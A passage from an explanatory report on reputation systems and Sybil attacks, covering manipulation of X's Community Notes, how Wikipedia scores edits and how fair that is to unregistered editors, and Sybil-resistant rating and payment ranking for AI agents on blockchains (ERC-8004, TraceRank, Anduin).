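Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack with ten accounts costs about $30.50, with $30 going to a month of phone plans and 50 cents to the labour of casting ten ratings. This leaves out the ratings that give the accounts their viewpoints. At the same 5 cents each, 100 ratings for each of the ten accounts would add $50. The accounts also have to be six months old. But an attacker can use them on many notes, which lowers the cost per note.

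### X's safeguards

The $30 estimate covers only the core model, and X has other defences around it. Four of the seven people who wrote *Gaming Consensus* work on Community Notes, and they describe several:

- *Correlated-rater detection* looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. X may drop their ratings or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change.
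- Another check recalculates each note's quality without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note has to wait for more ratings.
- A note needs at least four Helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale, and sometimes more.
- X also recalculates quality using only ratings that it has asked contributors for, and holds a note back if the two results differ too much.

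Correlated-rater detection works best against accounts that an attacker keeps reusing, because each new target adds to the pattern. Ten accounts that cooperate only once leave very little evidence. As with FoolsGold, honest people can also resemble each other. Contributors usually rate notes they come across while reading X, so those who follow the same politicians tend to rate many of the same notes, often in the same way. The limit on very active raters also affects enthusiasts, but it only delays the note and does not penalize the raters. Requiring support from both sides adds little protection, since accounts with manufactured viewpoints can supply it.

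In response to the study, X added a check that uses ratings solicited from a random sample of contributors. An attacker needs to choose which notes to rate, but most of the attacker's accounts won't be in the sample for a given note. If one rater in a hundred is eligible for each note, an attacker who needs ten ratings would need about 1,000 accounts, and the monthly phone bill would rise from $30 to $3,000. Everyone can still rate whatever they like, because X uses the random sample only as a check.

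Sampling alone would produce too few ratings, since one per cent of the average note's 70 ratings is less than one. X therefore has to ask for more through notifications and a feed of notes that need attention. People who respond to these requests may differ from other raters, and a genuine difference between the groups could hold back a good note. The study does not measure how often the safeguards catch attackers or delay honest notes.

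Solicited ratings protect against false approval but not against false rejection. X doesn't show a note that fails the check, but it has no corresponding rule to restore a good note that a group has voted down. Selvam and colleagues found that a handful of hostile ratings could push many Helpful notes below the threshold in the core model. X makes this slightly harder by sometimes letting a note keep its status until its quality falls below 0.39 instead of 0.40.

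### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

The best-documented political case concerns this kind of suppression. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British general election. They concentrated on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other accounts connected with the Conservative Party. They rated 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets Not Helpful and posted their own notes, sometimes in identical words, saying that no correction was needed. Two of the five were active almost exclusively during the election.

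An unusually high proportion of the notes that the five accounts opposed lost Helpful status. Five accounts could cause that loss when a note is close to the threshold. For example, a note with 57 Helpful ratings out of 70, spread evenly across viewpoints, has a quality of 0.41. Five more Not Helpful ratings, also evenly spread, would reduce it to 0.37.

But the figures don't prove that these five accounts were responsible. Notes on a party leader's tweets during an election attract many partisan raters, and some of the notes would have lost their status anyway. More people also see a note once X displays it, so later raters may be less sympathetic. The five accounts' objections were sometimes correct, and some of the notes survived. Indicator says only that the effort "appears" to have reduced the number of visible notes. It could not establish who ran the accounts, and X did not answer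 its questions.

Organisers can also coordinate ratings without false accounts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a particular note Not Helpful. The note had gained Helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it, and lost it about a day later. Researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other. Here too, the timing suggests that the appeal may have affected the note's status, but it doesn't show how many subscribers took part.

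Meta bases its own community notes on X's algorithm. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, has advised against introducing the notes just before or during major elections where safeguards are inadequate. It also recommends not introducing them in countries with a history of coordinated disinformation networks, because the system relies on raters being independent and acting in good faith.

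### What cross-group agreement costs

Even if nobody cheats, requiring both sides to agree means some accurate notes will never appear. In the simple model with equal numbers on each side, if everyone on one side marks a note Helpful, about 60% of the other side must do the same for it to appear. A correction that embarrasses one party may not reach that level, however good its sources are.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings. About one in ten notes appeared publicly, and the rate was lower for notes on prominent politicians, popular accounts, divisive issues and recent elections in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They conclude that Community Notes moderates polarising content too little by design. X could publish more of these notes by lowering the threshold or changing the penalties in the model, but either change would make it easier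 for one side alone to get a note published.

In June 2026, after the primary for mayor of Los Angeles, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a delay in an automated news feed, which had updated the other candidates' totals a minute before his. Across the two updates, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

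Contributors wrote 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes were accurate and cited sources such as the county's official results. None of the 60 gained Helpful status. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed. DiResta thinks the system works well for scams and faked images, where no political group wants the false version to be true. When a group does, it can block a note by refusing to agree with other raters. X can't tell from the ratings alone whether people in that group believe the claim, dislike the note or want to hide the truth.

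Because notes must wait for agreement, those that succeed take 26 hours on average, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. The delay and the high failure rate may drive contributors away. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of people who wrote their first note in early 2023 were still writing six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. When contributors leave, the scoring system loses the track records of those who had shown they were reliable.

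AI systems can now replace some of the lost writers. X opened the programme to AI accounts in late 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, counts 27 such accounts, 24 of them active. In the Los Angeles case, AI accounts wrote 13 of the notes. X's own AI drafting tool at first confirmed the false claim because the screenshots matched what news sites had briefly displayed. It later corrected its answer.

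Humans still rate every note that AI systems write, so the same filter and threshold apply. But AI can produce notes much faster than people can judge them. If the number of raters doesn't keep up, each note will get fewer ratings, and Selvam and colleagues found that notes with fewer ratings are generally easier to manipulate.

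## Wikipedia editors without accounts

Wikipedia lets anyone edit most articles immediately without an account, whereas Community Notes accepts only established accounts. Wikipedia relies on other people to *revert* bad edits, which means undoing them by restoring an earlier version of the page. Each edit is a signal that usually gets full weight or none, because the change is either kept or undone.

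People edit about 16 Wikipedia pages every second, according to *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023). Volunteer patrollers can't check every edit, so they use scores to decide which to check first. Wikipedia's public record of edits and reverts makes it possible to measure how often good edits come under suspicion.

### WikiTrust

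In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) proposed a way to score authors without asking people to rate each other. Authors gain reputation when later authors keep their changes and lose it when later authors quickly undo them. The method became the basis of WikiTrust, a browser add-on that highlighted doubtful text in orange. Its server has since gone offline.

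Whenever someone revises an article, the method looks back at up to ten earlier revisions by other people. Suppose one of them added n words and a fraction s of those words is still there. If the person now revising the article has reputation R, the earlier author gains

7.85 × s × n^0.6 × ln(1 + R)

A second rule covers the last three revisions and gives credit for deleting or rearranging text. It compares the current article with the versions just before and just after the author's edit. If the article has moved back towards the earlier version, the author loses reputation, and the method multiplies the loss by 19. An author still gains reputation when someone rewrites their paragraph, because the method treats a rewrite as a smaller change than a removal.

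Registered newcomers start at 0.1 on a scale that runs to 22,026. If a newcomer adds 100 words and an author with the highest reputation then makes a small change elsewhere in the article, the newcomer gains about 3,070 points under the two rules combined. If the second author is also a newcomer, the gain is about 29 points. An established author loses about 150 points when a newcomer reverts a contribution of this size, so experienced authors can undo vandalism without much fear of revenge.

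Authors without accounts keep a score of 0.1 permanently, because the method can't tell them apart. Adler and de Alfaro acknowledge that this is no better than the score of a proven vandal. As in Friedman and Resnick's game, a higher starting score would encourage whitewashing.

The low starting score doesn't prevent a Sybil attack. If one person alternates between two accounts, adding 100 words to an obscure article each time, the second account has more than 1,000 points after three edits, even if nobody else has read the text. Later research proved that a modified version of the method gives no extra reputation for coordinating several identities.

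Adler and de Alfaro tested the original version on the French Wikipedia's history up to July 2006. They checked whether a low reputation at the time of an edit predicted that the next few revisions would undo most of it. "Low" meant the bottom fifth of a logarithmic scale, or up to about 6.4 points. The results count words, so large edits matter more than small ones. The false-positive rates follow from the published figures:

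| | Registered authors only | Including unregistered authors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of low-reputation work that others soon undid (precision) | 24% | 49% |
| Share of undone work that came from low-reputation authors (recall) | 32% | 83% |
| Share of other work that came from low-reputation authors (false-positive rate) | 6% | 23% |

Including unregistered authors makes the predictions look much better, because other editors undid so much of their work. But it almost quadruples the share of lasting work that is treated as suspect. Unregistered authors can never leave the low band, although a registered newcomer can do so with a single contribution that others keep.

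Survival is also an imperfect measure of quality. Seven volunteers judged 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia. They rated 66% of short-lived edits by low-reputation authors as bad and 19% as good, compared with 16% bad and 68% good for short-lived edits by everyone else. Some good edits disappear because the news they describe has changed, or because an editor has moved the text to another article.

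### Scoring the edit instead of the author

Machine-learning models can score a person's first edit by its content. ORES, a system that Wikimedia built for patrollers, estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Wikimedia trained it on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them. Wikimedia's newer *revert-risk* models estimate the probability that other editors will revert an edit. One version uses a language model to analyse changed text in 47 languages. Another works in any language because it relies on features such as the number of references, images and links, along with data about the edit.

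The harm to honest editors depends mainly on the score at which the system acts. Wikimedia's engineers choose a low threshold for highlighting edits that a person should check. They aim to highlight about 15% of the edits that nobody reverts. Automoderator, a program that reverts edits by itself, uses a much higher threshold.

Figures for the any-language model at both thresholds are available for the Turkish Wikipedia. The first column comes from *Run analysis to retrieve thresholds for high impact wikis*, and the second from *Analyse the reverts on trwiki that were not reverted by Automoderator*, which covers July 2024. Both are pages on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker.

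| | Score of 0.61: highlight for a person | Score of 0.99: revert automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 42% | About 93% |
| Recall | 85% | Under 1% |
| False-positive rate | 15% | About 0.01% |
| Good edits flagged per 1,000 edits | 133 | About 0.06 |

An edit counts as "good" at the lower threshold if nobody reverted it, and at the higher threshold if someone later undid Automoderator's revert. By the second measure, about 7% of Automoderator's 39 reverts that month were possible mistakes, or roughly one every ten days. The true number could be higher, since a newcomer may not know how to object and nobody else may notice. The last two figures in that column assume that editors reverted the same share of edits in July as in the larger sample.

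Automoderator made few mistakes because it reverted few edits. People reverted 4,874 other edits in the same month, and about 10% of their reverts were possible mistakes. Lowering the threshold would make the program more useful but less accurate. Wikimedia Phabricator's *How many edits would Automoderator revert per day at different caution levels* used 2022 data to forecast 46 automatic reverts a day on the English Wikipedia at a threshold of 0.99 and 308 at 0.97. At the Turkish error rate, about three of the 46 would be mistakes.

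Accuracy falls quickly below the top scores. A Wikimedia employee checked by hand about 200 English edits scored by the language-model version, and counted doubtful cases as errors. *Repeat Automoderator testing process with Multilingual Revert Risk data*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, reports that 91% of the edits scored around 0.99 deserved a revert, compared with 75% at 0.95 and 38% at 0.90. This was an informal check by one person, but tests on German and Russian edits showed a similar decline.

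The base rate matters as much here as in the earlier example with 10,000 sessions. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Infrastructure Request* gives results for many more wikis at the same 15% false-positive rate. On the German Wikipedia, where people revert 4% of edits instead of 11%, recall is 80% but precision is 18%. Of every 1,000 edits, the model flags 32 that people revert and 144 that stay. On the Urdu Wikipedia, people revert only about one edit in 500, and 99% of the flagged edits stay.

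### Bias against unregistered editors

Content-based scores can still depend heavily on who made the edit. Of the 137 features in the model by Trokhymovych and colleagues, the most influential was whether the editor was unregistered. In their test data, from a week in July 2022, people reverted about 24% of unregistered edits and 3% of registered ones. Unregistered edits were therefore about eight times as likely to be reverted, although about three-quarters of them stayed.

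ORES exaggerated this difference. It flagged unregistered edits 20 times as often as registered ones, while the new model flagged them 9.5 times as often.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also trained a version without any user information. The ratio fell to 3.1, but this version was less accurate overall. When both versions are set to catch three-quarters of the edits that people revert, the one with user information wrongly flags about 135 of every 1,000 edits, and the one without it about 210.

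For unregistered editors, leaving out user information lowered precision only from 43% to 42% at the same recall. Knowing that an editor is unregistered can't help a model tell one unregistered editor from another. It mainly reduces the number of registered editors the model flags.

A fair ratio is hard to determine because the ratio of eight comes from human reverts, and patrollers can see whether an editor is registered. If patrollers treat unregistered editors too harshly, a model trained on their decisions will too.

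### Do flags make reverts fairer?

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, studied what happens when patrollers see a flag based on an ORES score. They used data from 23 Wikipedias between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit that scores just above a threshold gets a coloured flag, while an almost identical edit just below it doesn't. Comparing the two shows the effect of the flag itself. These are the average percentages of edits that other people reverted within 48 hours:

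| Flag | Editors | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| | Registered | 4.6 | 14.3 |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5 | 50.2 |
| | Registered | 15.5 | 44.5 |

Without a flag, patrollers reverted unregistered edits two to three times as often as registered edits with similar scores. With a flag, the rates were much closer. Flags led patrollers to revert edits from both groups more often, but the increase was proportionally larger for registered editors.

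TeBlunthuis and colleagues counted a revert as unfair if a third editor later undid it. The flag reduced the unfair share of reverts against unregistered editors from 3.08% to 2.81% at the "likely damaging" threshold, and from 3.33% to 2.92% at "very likely damaging". It had no clear effect at "maybe damaging".

Flags slightly reduced the share of reverts that were unfair, but unregistered people lost more good edits because patrollers reverted more edits overall. Out of 1,000 unregistered edits just below the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers revert 335, about 10 of them unfairly. Just above it, they revert 502, about 14 of them unfairly. Many unfair reverts may go unnoticed, so the true numbers of unfair reverts are probably higher on both sides of the threshold.

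Among registered editors, the flags hurt newcomers most. Editors without a profile page are usually new. A "maybe damaging" flag raised the share of their edits that others reverted, from 5.6% to 18.1%. For editors with a profile page, the share rose only from 4.0% to 7.4%.

### Newcomers who leave

In 2013, Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl argued in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that Wikipedia's methods of quality control, including reverts, were driving away well-meaning newcomers and contributing to a decline in the number of active editors. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), which describes a vandalism detector for Wikimedia's database Wikidata, cites this work as a reason to avoid bias against newcomers and unregistered editors.

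Some of those newcomers might have left anyway, since people who put little effort into an edit may also have little interest in staying. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which editors did better work after someone reverted them, but they note that newcomers are especially likely to leave if nobody explains what they did wrong.

Even a moderate false-positive rate eventually affects most newcomers. If a system flags 15% of good edits, each independently, someone whose first five edits are good has a 56% chance of at least one flag. Most flags don't lead to a revert, but anyone who leaves after an unfair revert never builds the record that would have protected them.

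### Requiring accounts

A wiki could avoid the problem of unregistered editors by requiring an account to edit, as the Portuguese Wikipedia does. The company Fandom hosts wikis about games, films and television, and 136 of them introduced this requirement after letting people edit without accounts. Hill and Shaw (2020) treated the start of each wiki's requirement as a natural experiment to estimate its effect.

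As expected, the number of low-quality contributions fell. But *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, the Community Data Science Collective's summary of its own study, reports that high-quality contributions fell by much more. Some of the lost work would have come from people who already had accounts. Hill and Shaw suggest that contributions from unregistered users, even poor ones, had been prompting registered users to edit.

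This harm would not appear in any false-positive rate, because an operator can count the good edits that a filter rejects but not the ones that people never make. The measured fall in bad edits could be exaggerated, because wikis may introduce the requirement during an unusual burst of vandalism that would probably have passed anyway. That wouldn't explain why good edits fell further. Fandom's wikis are also much smaller than the large Wikipedias, so the effect on the large Wikipedias could be different.

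Wikimedia is encouraging people to register but still lets them edit without an account. In June 2026 it planned to show a clearer message to logged-out people who start editing on its mobile sites. In an experiment, the message increased account creation by 27%, according to Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026).

### Temporary accounts

Until recently, Wikipedia publicly identified unregistered editors by their IP address, the number assigned to their internet connection. It now gives them a temporary account with a name such as ~2025-01234-78. The English Wikipedia made the change in November 2025, after more than a thousand other wikis (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). Temporary accounts were still in use in mid-2026.

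Wikipedia creates a temporary account when someone first edits without logging in, and links it to a cookie in their browser. The account lasts for at most 90 days. Anyone who deletes the cookie or switches to another device gets a new account.

An IP address didn't reliably identify one person. Internet providers often reassign addresses, and Wikipedia's IP users page explains that patrollers therefore often couldn't tell a newcomer from someone returning. People at the same school or office could also share an address and any bad reputation it had. A temporary account avoids both problems while the cookie lasts. A method like WikiTrust could therefore let unregistered editors earn some reputation instead of fixing their score at 0.1. But they would lose it within 90 days, and vandals could discard a bad score at any time.

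Temporary accounts also make it harder for the public, outside researchers and public scoring tools to link several identities to one source. Administrators and some other trusted editors can still look up the IP addresses to investigate abuse. But according to Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*, they can't publicly connect an account to its address when explaining a block.

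The change can also affect existing scores. Wikimedia's *Trust and Safety Product/Temporary Accounts/For developers* warns that older software may recognise unregistered editors by a user number of zero, which temporary accounts don't have. A model that relied on this number would treat every temporary account as registered. That would remove a source of bias against the people using these accounts, but make the model less accurate unless someone retrained it.

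So far, the change seems to have had little effect on how many people edit. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before and after it on the English and Spanish Wikipedias, Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons. The number of edits, the share by logged-out people, new registrations and the total number of blocks did not change significantly, but IP addresses made up a smaller share of blocks. The analysis did not measure whether patrollers made more mistakes, and the 30 days ended before any of the new accounts reached the 90-day limit.

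## Reviews and payments for AI agents on public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Its entries are permanent, unlike a temporary Wikipedia account, and nobody can edit old ones. Each entry belongs to an *address*, a kind of account that anyone can create in seconds without giving a name, so whitewashing is still easy.

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, now use public blockchains to pay for services from providers they have never dealt with. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard way to register agents and collect feedback about them. The standard has been running on Ethereum since January 2026.

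### ERC-8004

The standard defines three public registries:

- The identity registry issues a numbered token for each agent, with a link to a file that describes its services. The owner can transfer the token, so a good record could be sold along with the agent.
- The reputation registry stores feedback. Each entry is a number with two optional tags to show what it measures, such as quality or uptime.
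- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet running in May 2026.

Any address can rate an agent without having used it, except the known addresses of the agent's owner and authorised operators. An owner can get around this ban by sending a little money to a new address and rating the agent from there. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the median fee for leaving a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains.

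ERC-8004 has no official overall score. A user can ask for an agent's average rating, but must supply a list of reviewers to include. Each user therefore needs an anchor, a set of reviewers they already trust. The standard's designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

The average is also easy to distort because ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, mostly because reviewers had entered an agent's revenue in dollars. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

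(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any chosen value τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this. Even then, an attacker on Base could halve the agent's average with 1,552 ratings of zero, for about $4 in fees.

### Suspected Sybil reviewers

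Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BSC and Base up to 13 May 2026, covering 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had both a valid description file and a declared service.

The researchers traced money to find Sybil reviewers. A new address can't pay fees until someone sends it coins. If several reviewers' first coins came from the same address, directly or through a chain of other addresses, the researchers treated those reviewers as a suspected group. They applied the same rule across blockchains, but ignored money from smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because these may be shared infrastructure.

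The researchers then removed all the suspects' ratings and recalculated the scores:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers under suspicion | 73.6% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings that came from them | 37.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents with any suspect ratings | 26.1% | 75.8% | 96.8% |
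| Share of rated agents with no ratings after removal | 15.5% | 72.3% | 89.4% |
| Median change in score for agents that had both kinds of rating | −7.0 | +10.3 | +9.0 |

An appendix to the study gives slightly different results, with 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of rated agents having no ratings left. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for making payments between agents safer, repeats those figures. In the appendix, the median score on Ethereum falls by 11.0 points overall and by 15.9 points among agents with a valid file and a declared service, the agents a buyer is most likely to choose.

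Both sets of figures show that most rated agents on BSC and Base would lose all their ratings. The changes in the remaining scores are much less certain. For Base, the appendix reports that 92.6% of ratings are flagged instead of 94.7%, and that the median rise is 0.2 points instead of 9.0.

### How reliable the labels are

Outsiders don't know who controls these addresses, so the researchers could not calculate a false-positive rate. Their best supporting evidence is how the reviewers behaved. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, including 6,295 within 24 hours. These were about three-quarters of all the ratings on that blockchain. On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the 80 then stopped transacting. They are very unlikely to have been independent customers, but the main rule would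 have missed them because the operator funded them through a smart contract.

The rule could also flag innocent people, because a shared funder is weak evidence of common control. Customers who withdraw their first coins from the same exchange may share a funder, and so may users of a platform that pays newcomers' fees. In the study, an account linked to one platform, Nookplot, had registered 6,975 agents on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses.

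Automated rating is not necessarily dishonest. A service that checks whether agents are online would also rate many of them in quick succession with the same tags. On BSC and Base, the suspect reviewers typically gave an agent lower scores than its other reviewers did. Owners praising their own agents would have given higher scores, but some of the suspects may have been attacking rivals.

Reviewers can attach proof of payment to a rating, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings came with such proof, and the study flagged 713 of them. Yet the researchers found the cited payment on the blockchain for 669 of the 770, so more than 600 of the flagged ratings must refer to real payments. Either the manipulators were moving real money, possibly to themselves, or the rule flags many real customers. The blockchain doesn't show which, because nearly all the payments went into a shared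 holding account before reaching any provider.

A careful attacker can avoid the rule by funding each address from a different source. The labelled groups are therefore best treated as leads to investigate, and the true number of Sybil reviewers could be higher or lower than the number labelled.

### When filtering leaves nothing

An agent may be good even if all its ratings are suspect. Removing those ratings leaves the agent without a score, and reducing their weights equally doesn't change their average.

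Reducing the weight does help if the score starts at a neutral value and moves only as evidence accumulates. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, describe Cairn, a service that works this way. AI agents use it to rate tools, data sources and other agents from 0 to 1. If the ratings have a total weight of n and their weighted sum is g, Cairn calculates

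- an estimate, (g + 1)/(n + 2)
- a confidence level, c = n/(n + 3)
- a score, c × estimate + (1 − c) × 0.5.

Ten new perfect ratings with full weight give an agent a score of 0.82 and a confidence of 0.77. The same ratings at a tenth of the weight give a score of 0.54 and a confidence of 0.25. An agent with no ratings has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0. The confidence lets a user tell an unknown agent from one that many others have found mediocre. The weight of each rating halves every three days, so an agent needs a steady supply of new ratings.

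A filter can also cut off the supply of ratings. In a simulation, Chard and colleagues tested how well Cairn identified agents that always gave wrong answers. They measured this by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect test. F1 was 1.00 when users chose agents at random and 0.94 when they chose in proportion to the scores. But when users chose only agents above a minimum score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody tried the doubtful agents and produced the ratings that would have exposed them. EigenTrust avoids this by reserving a tenth of downloads for peers with a score of zero.

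Cairn's scores still depend on an honest majority. In the simulation, attackers who gave every other agent a zero did little harm while they were clearly a minority. As their share of the raters approached half, the system began to misjudge almost all the honest agents.

### Payments as endorsements

Accepting reviews only from paying customers would remove almost all existing reviews. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents use, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. But there are far more payments than reviews, so some researchers use the payments as evidence.

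Most of these payments go through x402, a protocol for buying things from websites automatically. The server replies to a request with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. The blockchain then records who paid whom, how much and when. Counting payments would be a poor way to score providers, since a provider can pay itself from other addresses and lose only the fees.

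TraceRank, which Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, proposed in October 2025, takes account of who is paying:

1. Each address i gets a *seed score* sᵢ from outside information, such as its owner's trading record or standing on a social network. Addresses with no such information get zero.
2. A payment of v dollars counts as ln(1 + v), and its value declines with age.
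3. The score of address i is rᵢ = sᵢ + α Σ wⱼᵢrⱼ. Here wⱼᵢ is payer j's share of all the payments to i, as valued in step 2, and α is a number below 1.

Suppose 10,000 new addresses each pay $1 to a spam service, while 50 reputable traders each pay $100 for background checks. The spam service has more customers and twice the revenue. But if its customers all score zero, the service scores zero too. If the traders each score 1 and α is 0.8, the background-check service scores 0.8.

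The formula has weaknesses that this example doesn't show. Because the shares wⱼᵢ add up to 1, a service's score depends on the average reputation of its payers, however few there are. A scam whose only payment was one cent from one trader would also score 0.8. A competitor could also halve the background-check service's score by sending it 333 payments of $1 from a new address, which would lower the average.

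TraceRank is only as reliable as its seed scores. Shi and Joo suggest ERC-8004 feedback as one possible source for these scores, but this would bring in the false reviews that TraceRank is supposed to avoid. They report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works on real payments.

### Anduin

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) needs no seed scores. It uses maximum flow, which limits false peers in file-sharing networks, and starts from each buyer's own past payments. Other customers of the same providers, called *co-users*, link the buyer to new providers.

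Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to provider P. One co-user has paid $8 to P and $8 to a new provider, Q. Another has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate Q for this buyer:

- In the *flow* rating, both co-users share the buyer's $4, so Q scores 4.
- In the *sum* rating, each co-user gets a separate copy of the $4. The first contributes 4 and the second 1, so Q scores 5.
- In the *amplified* rating, the co-users pool their copies and can use up to $8 between them, so Q scores 8.

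An attacker's fake buyers can pay the attacker's own provider any amount and lose only the fees. But to become co-users, they must also pay an honest provider that the real buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that, under all three methods, the attacker's rating can't exceed the total of these payments, however many fake buyers there are. *AgentValve* uses a similar limit, based on how much trust honest agents extend to a group of suspects.

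The researchers collected 66 million x402 payments over 157 days, from March to August 2026. The payments came from 162,882 buyers and totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. For the main test, they calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June and checked them against what buyers did in the next 30 days. The test covered only the 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider they had not used before.

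They measured how often each method ranked that provider first, out of 381 candidates on average. They then simulated an attack by adding a false provider and any number of fake buyers to the data, and calculated the least the attacker would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers:

| Rating method | Buyer's next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
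|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating is nearly as accurate as counting co-users, and taking first place costs an attacker 23 times as much. First place costs $8,259, which is 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers spent in the 90 days. A place in the top five costs 4.0% of that total, and a place in the top 25 costs 1.3%. The plain flow rating is less useful because it gave tied scores for 78% of buyers.

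An attacker can also target only the most profitable buyers. Reaching first place for the largest buyer alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of the $12,612 that buyer spent. The attacker would recover this cost by winning 3% of the buyer's future spending over a similar period. The real cost may be lower, since the attacker receives the services it pays for and could use or resell them.

The proof assumes that no honest co-user has paid the attacker's provider. A provider that uses camouflage will have honest customers, so the limit doesn't apply to it. The proof also assumes that the buyer has never paid any provider the attacker controls. If a buyer once paid such a provider $1, each fake co-user can add $1 to the sum or amplified rating of the attacker's next provider, for about 3.4 cents in fees. The flow rating limits the total gain from that earlier payment to $1.

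A payment is also weak evidence that the buyer was satisfied. Under x402, the buyer authorises the payment before seeing the result, so a cheated buyer still appears to endorse the provider. Repeat payments are better evidence, but 51% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a buyer paid a provider, rather than the amount paid, the amplified rating ranked the right provider first for 25.5% of buyers.

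### Buyers with little history

A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no ratings from Anduin. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with a vetted list of providers, which means relying on an outside source of trust. New providers also have no rating until a co-user pays them.

Ratings appear after a single payment, but they are cheap to manipulate. Suppose a buyer has paid one cent to one provider, and the best honest candidate has ten co-users. Under the sum method, each co-user adds at most one cent, so the candidate scores at most 10 cents. An attacker can beat that score with 11 fake buyers for about 48 cents, most of which goes to fees.

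Most buyers may never build much more history than this. Of the 136,646 buyers in the 90-day data, only 3,656 made any payment in the following 30 days. The accuracy figures come from 813 of these returning buyers and may not apply to other buyers. A short record also limits which providers the system can suggest. The provider a test buyer chose next was among the candidates 91% of the time with 90 days of payments, compared with 71% of the time with 15 days.

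### Trust earned on one skill

A single score also doesn't show which tasks an agent is good at. An orchestrator, a program that assigns tasks to agents, may get the best results by using one agent for making payments and another for sending messages. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) studies separate scores for each skill, based on results that a program can check.

An agent may have tried a particular skill only once or twice, so their method also borrows evidence from related skills. If the agent has n results on the skill itself with an average of x, and m results on related skills with an average of y, its score is

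(nx + βmy) / (n + βm)

They set β at 0.1, so a result on a related skill counts a tenth as much as a direct one. An agent that has completed one of two phone tasks and 18 of 20 related tasks scores (1 + 1.8)/(2 + 2) = 0.7 for phone tasks.

In simulations, borrowing helped when agents differed widely, had few results on each skill and tended to do similarly well on related skills. With one result per skill, it cut *regret*, the average gap in true ability between the chosen agent and the best one for the skill, from 0.176 to 0.107. Borrowing made little difference when there were plenty of direct results, and borrowing a fixed amount made the choices worse when the skills were unrelated.

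Separate scores helped only slightly on real data. Xia and Wang used published results for 14 AI agents on AppWorld, a test in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps. The best single agent succeeded at 48.8% of 168 tasks, and choosing the best agent for each of seven apps raised this to 54.2%. This gain may be an overestimate because they chose the agents using the same tasks on which they measured success, so choosing one for each app could not do worse than using a single agent. On a harder set of 380 tasks, the average score rose by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 on the first set.

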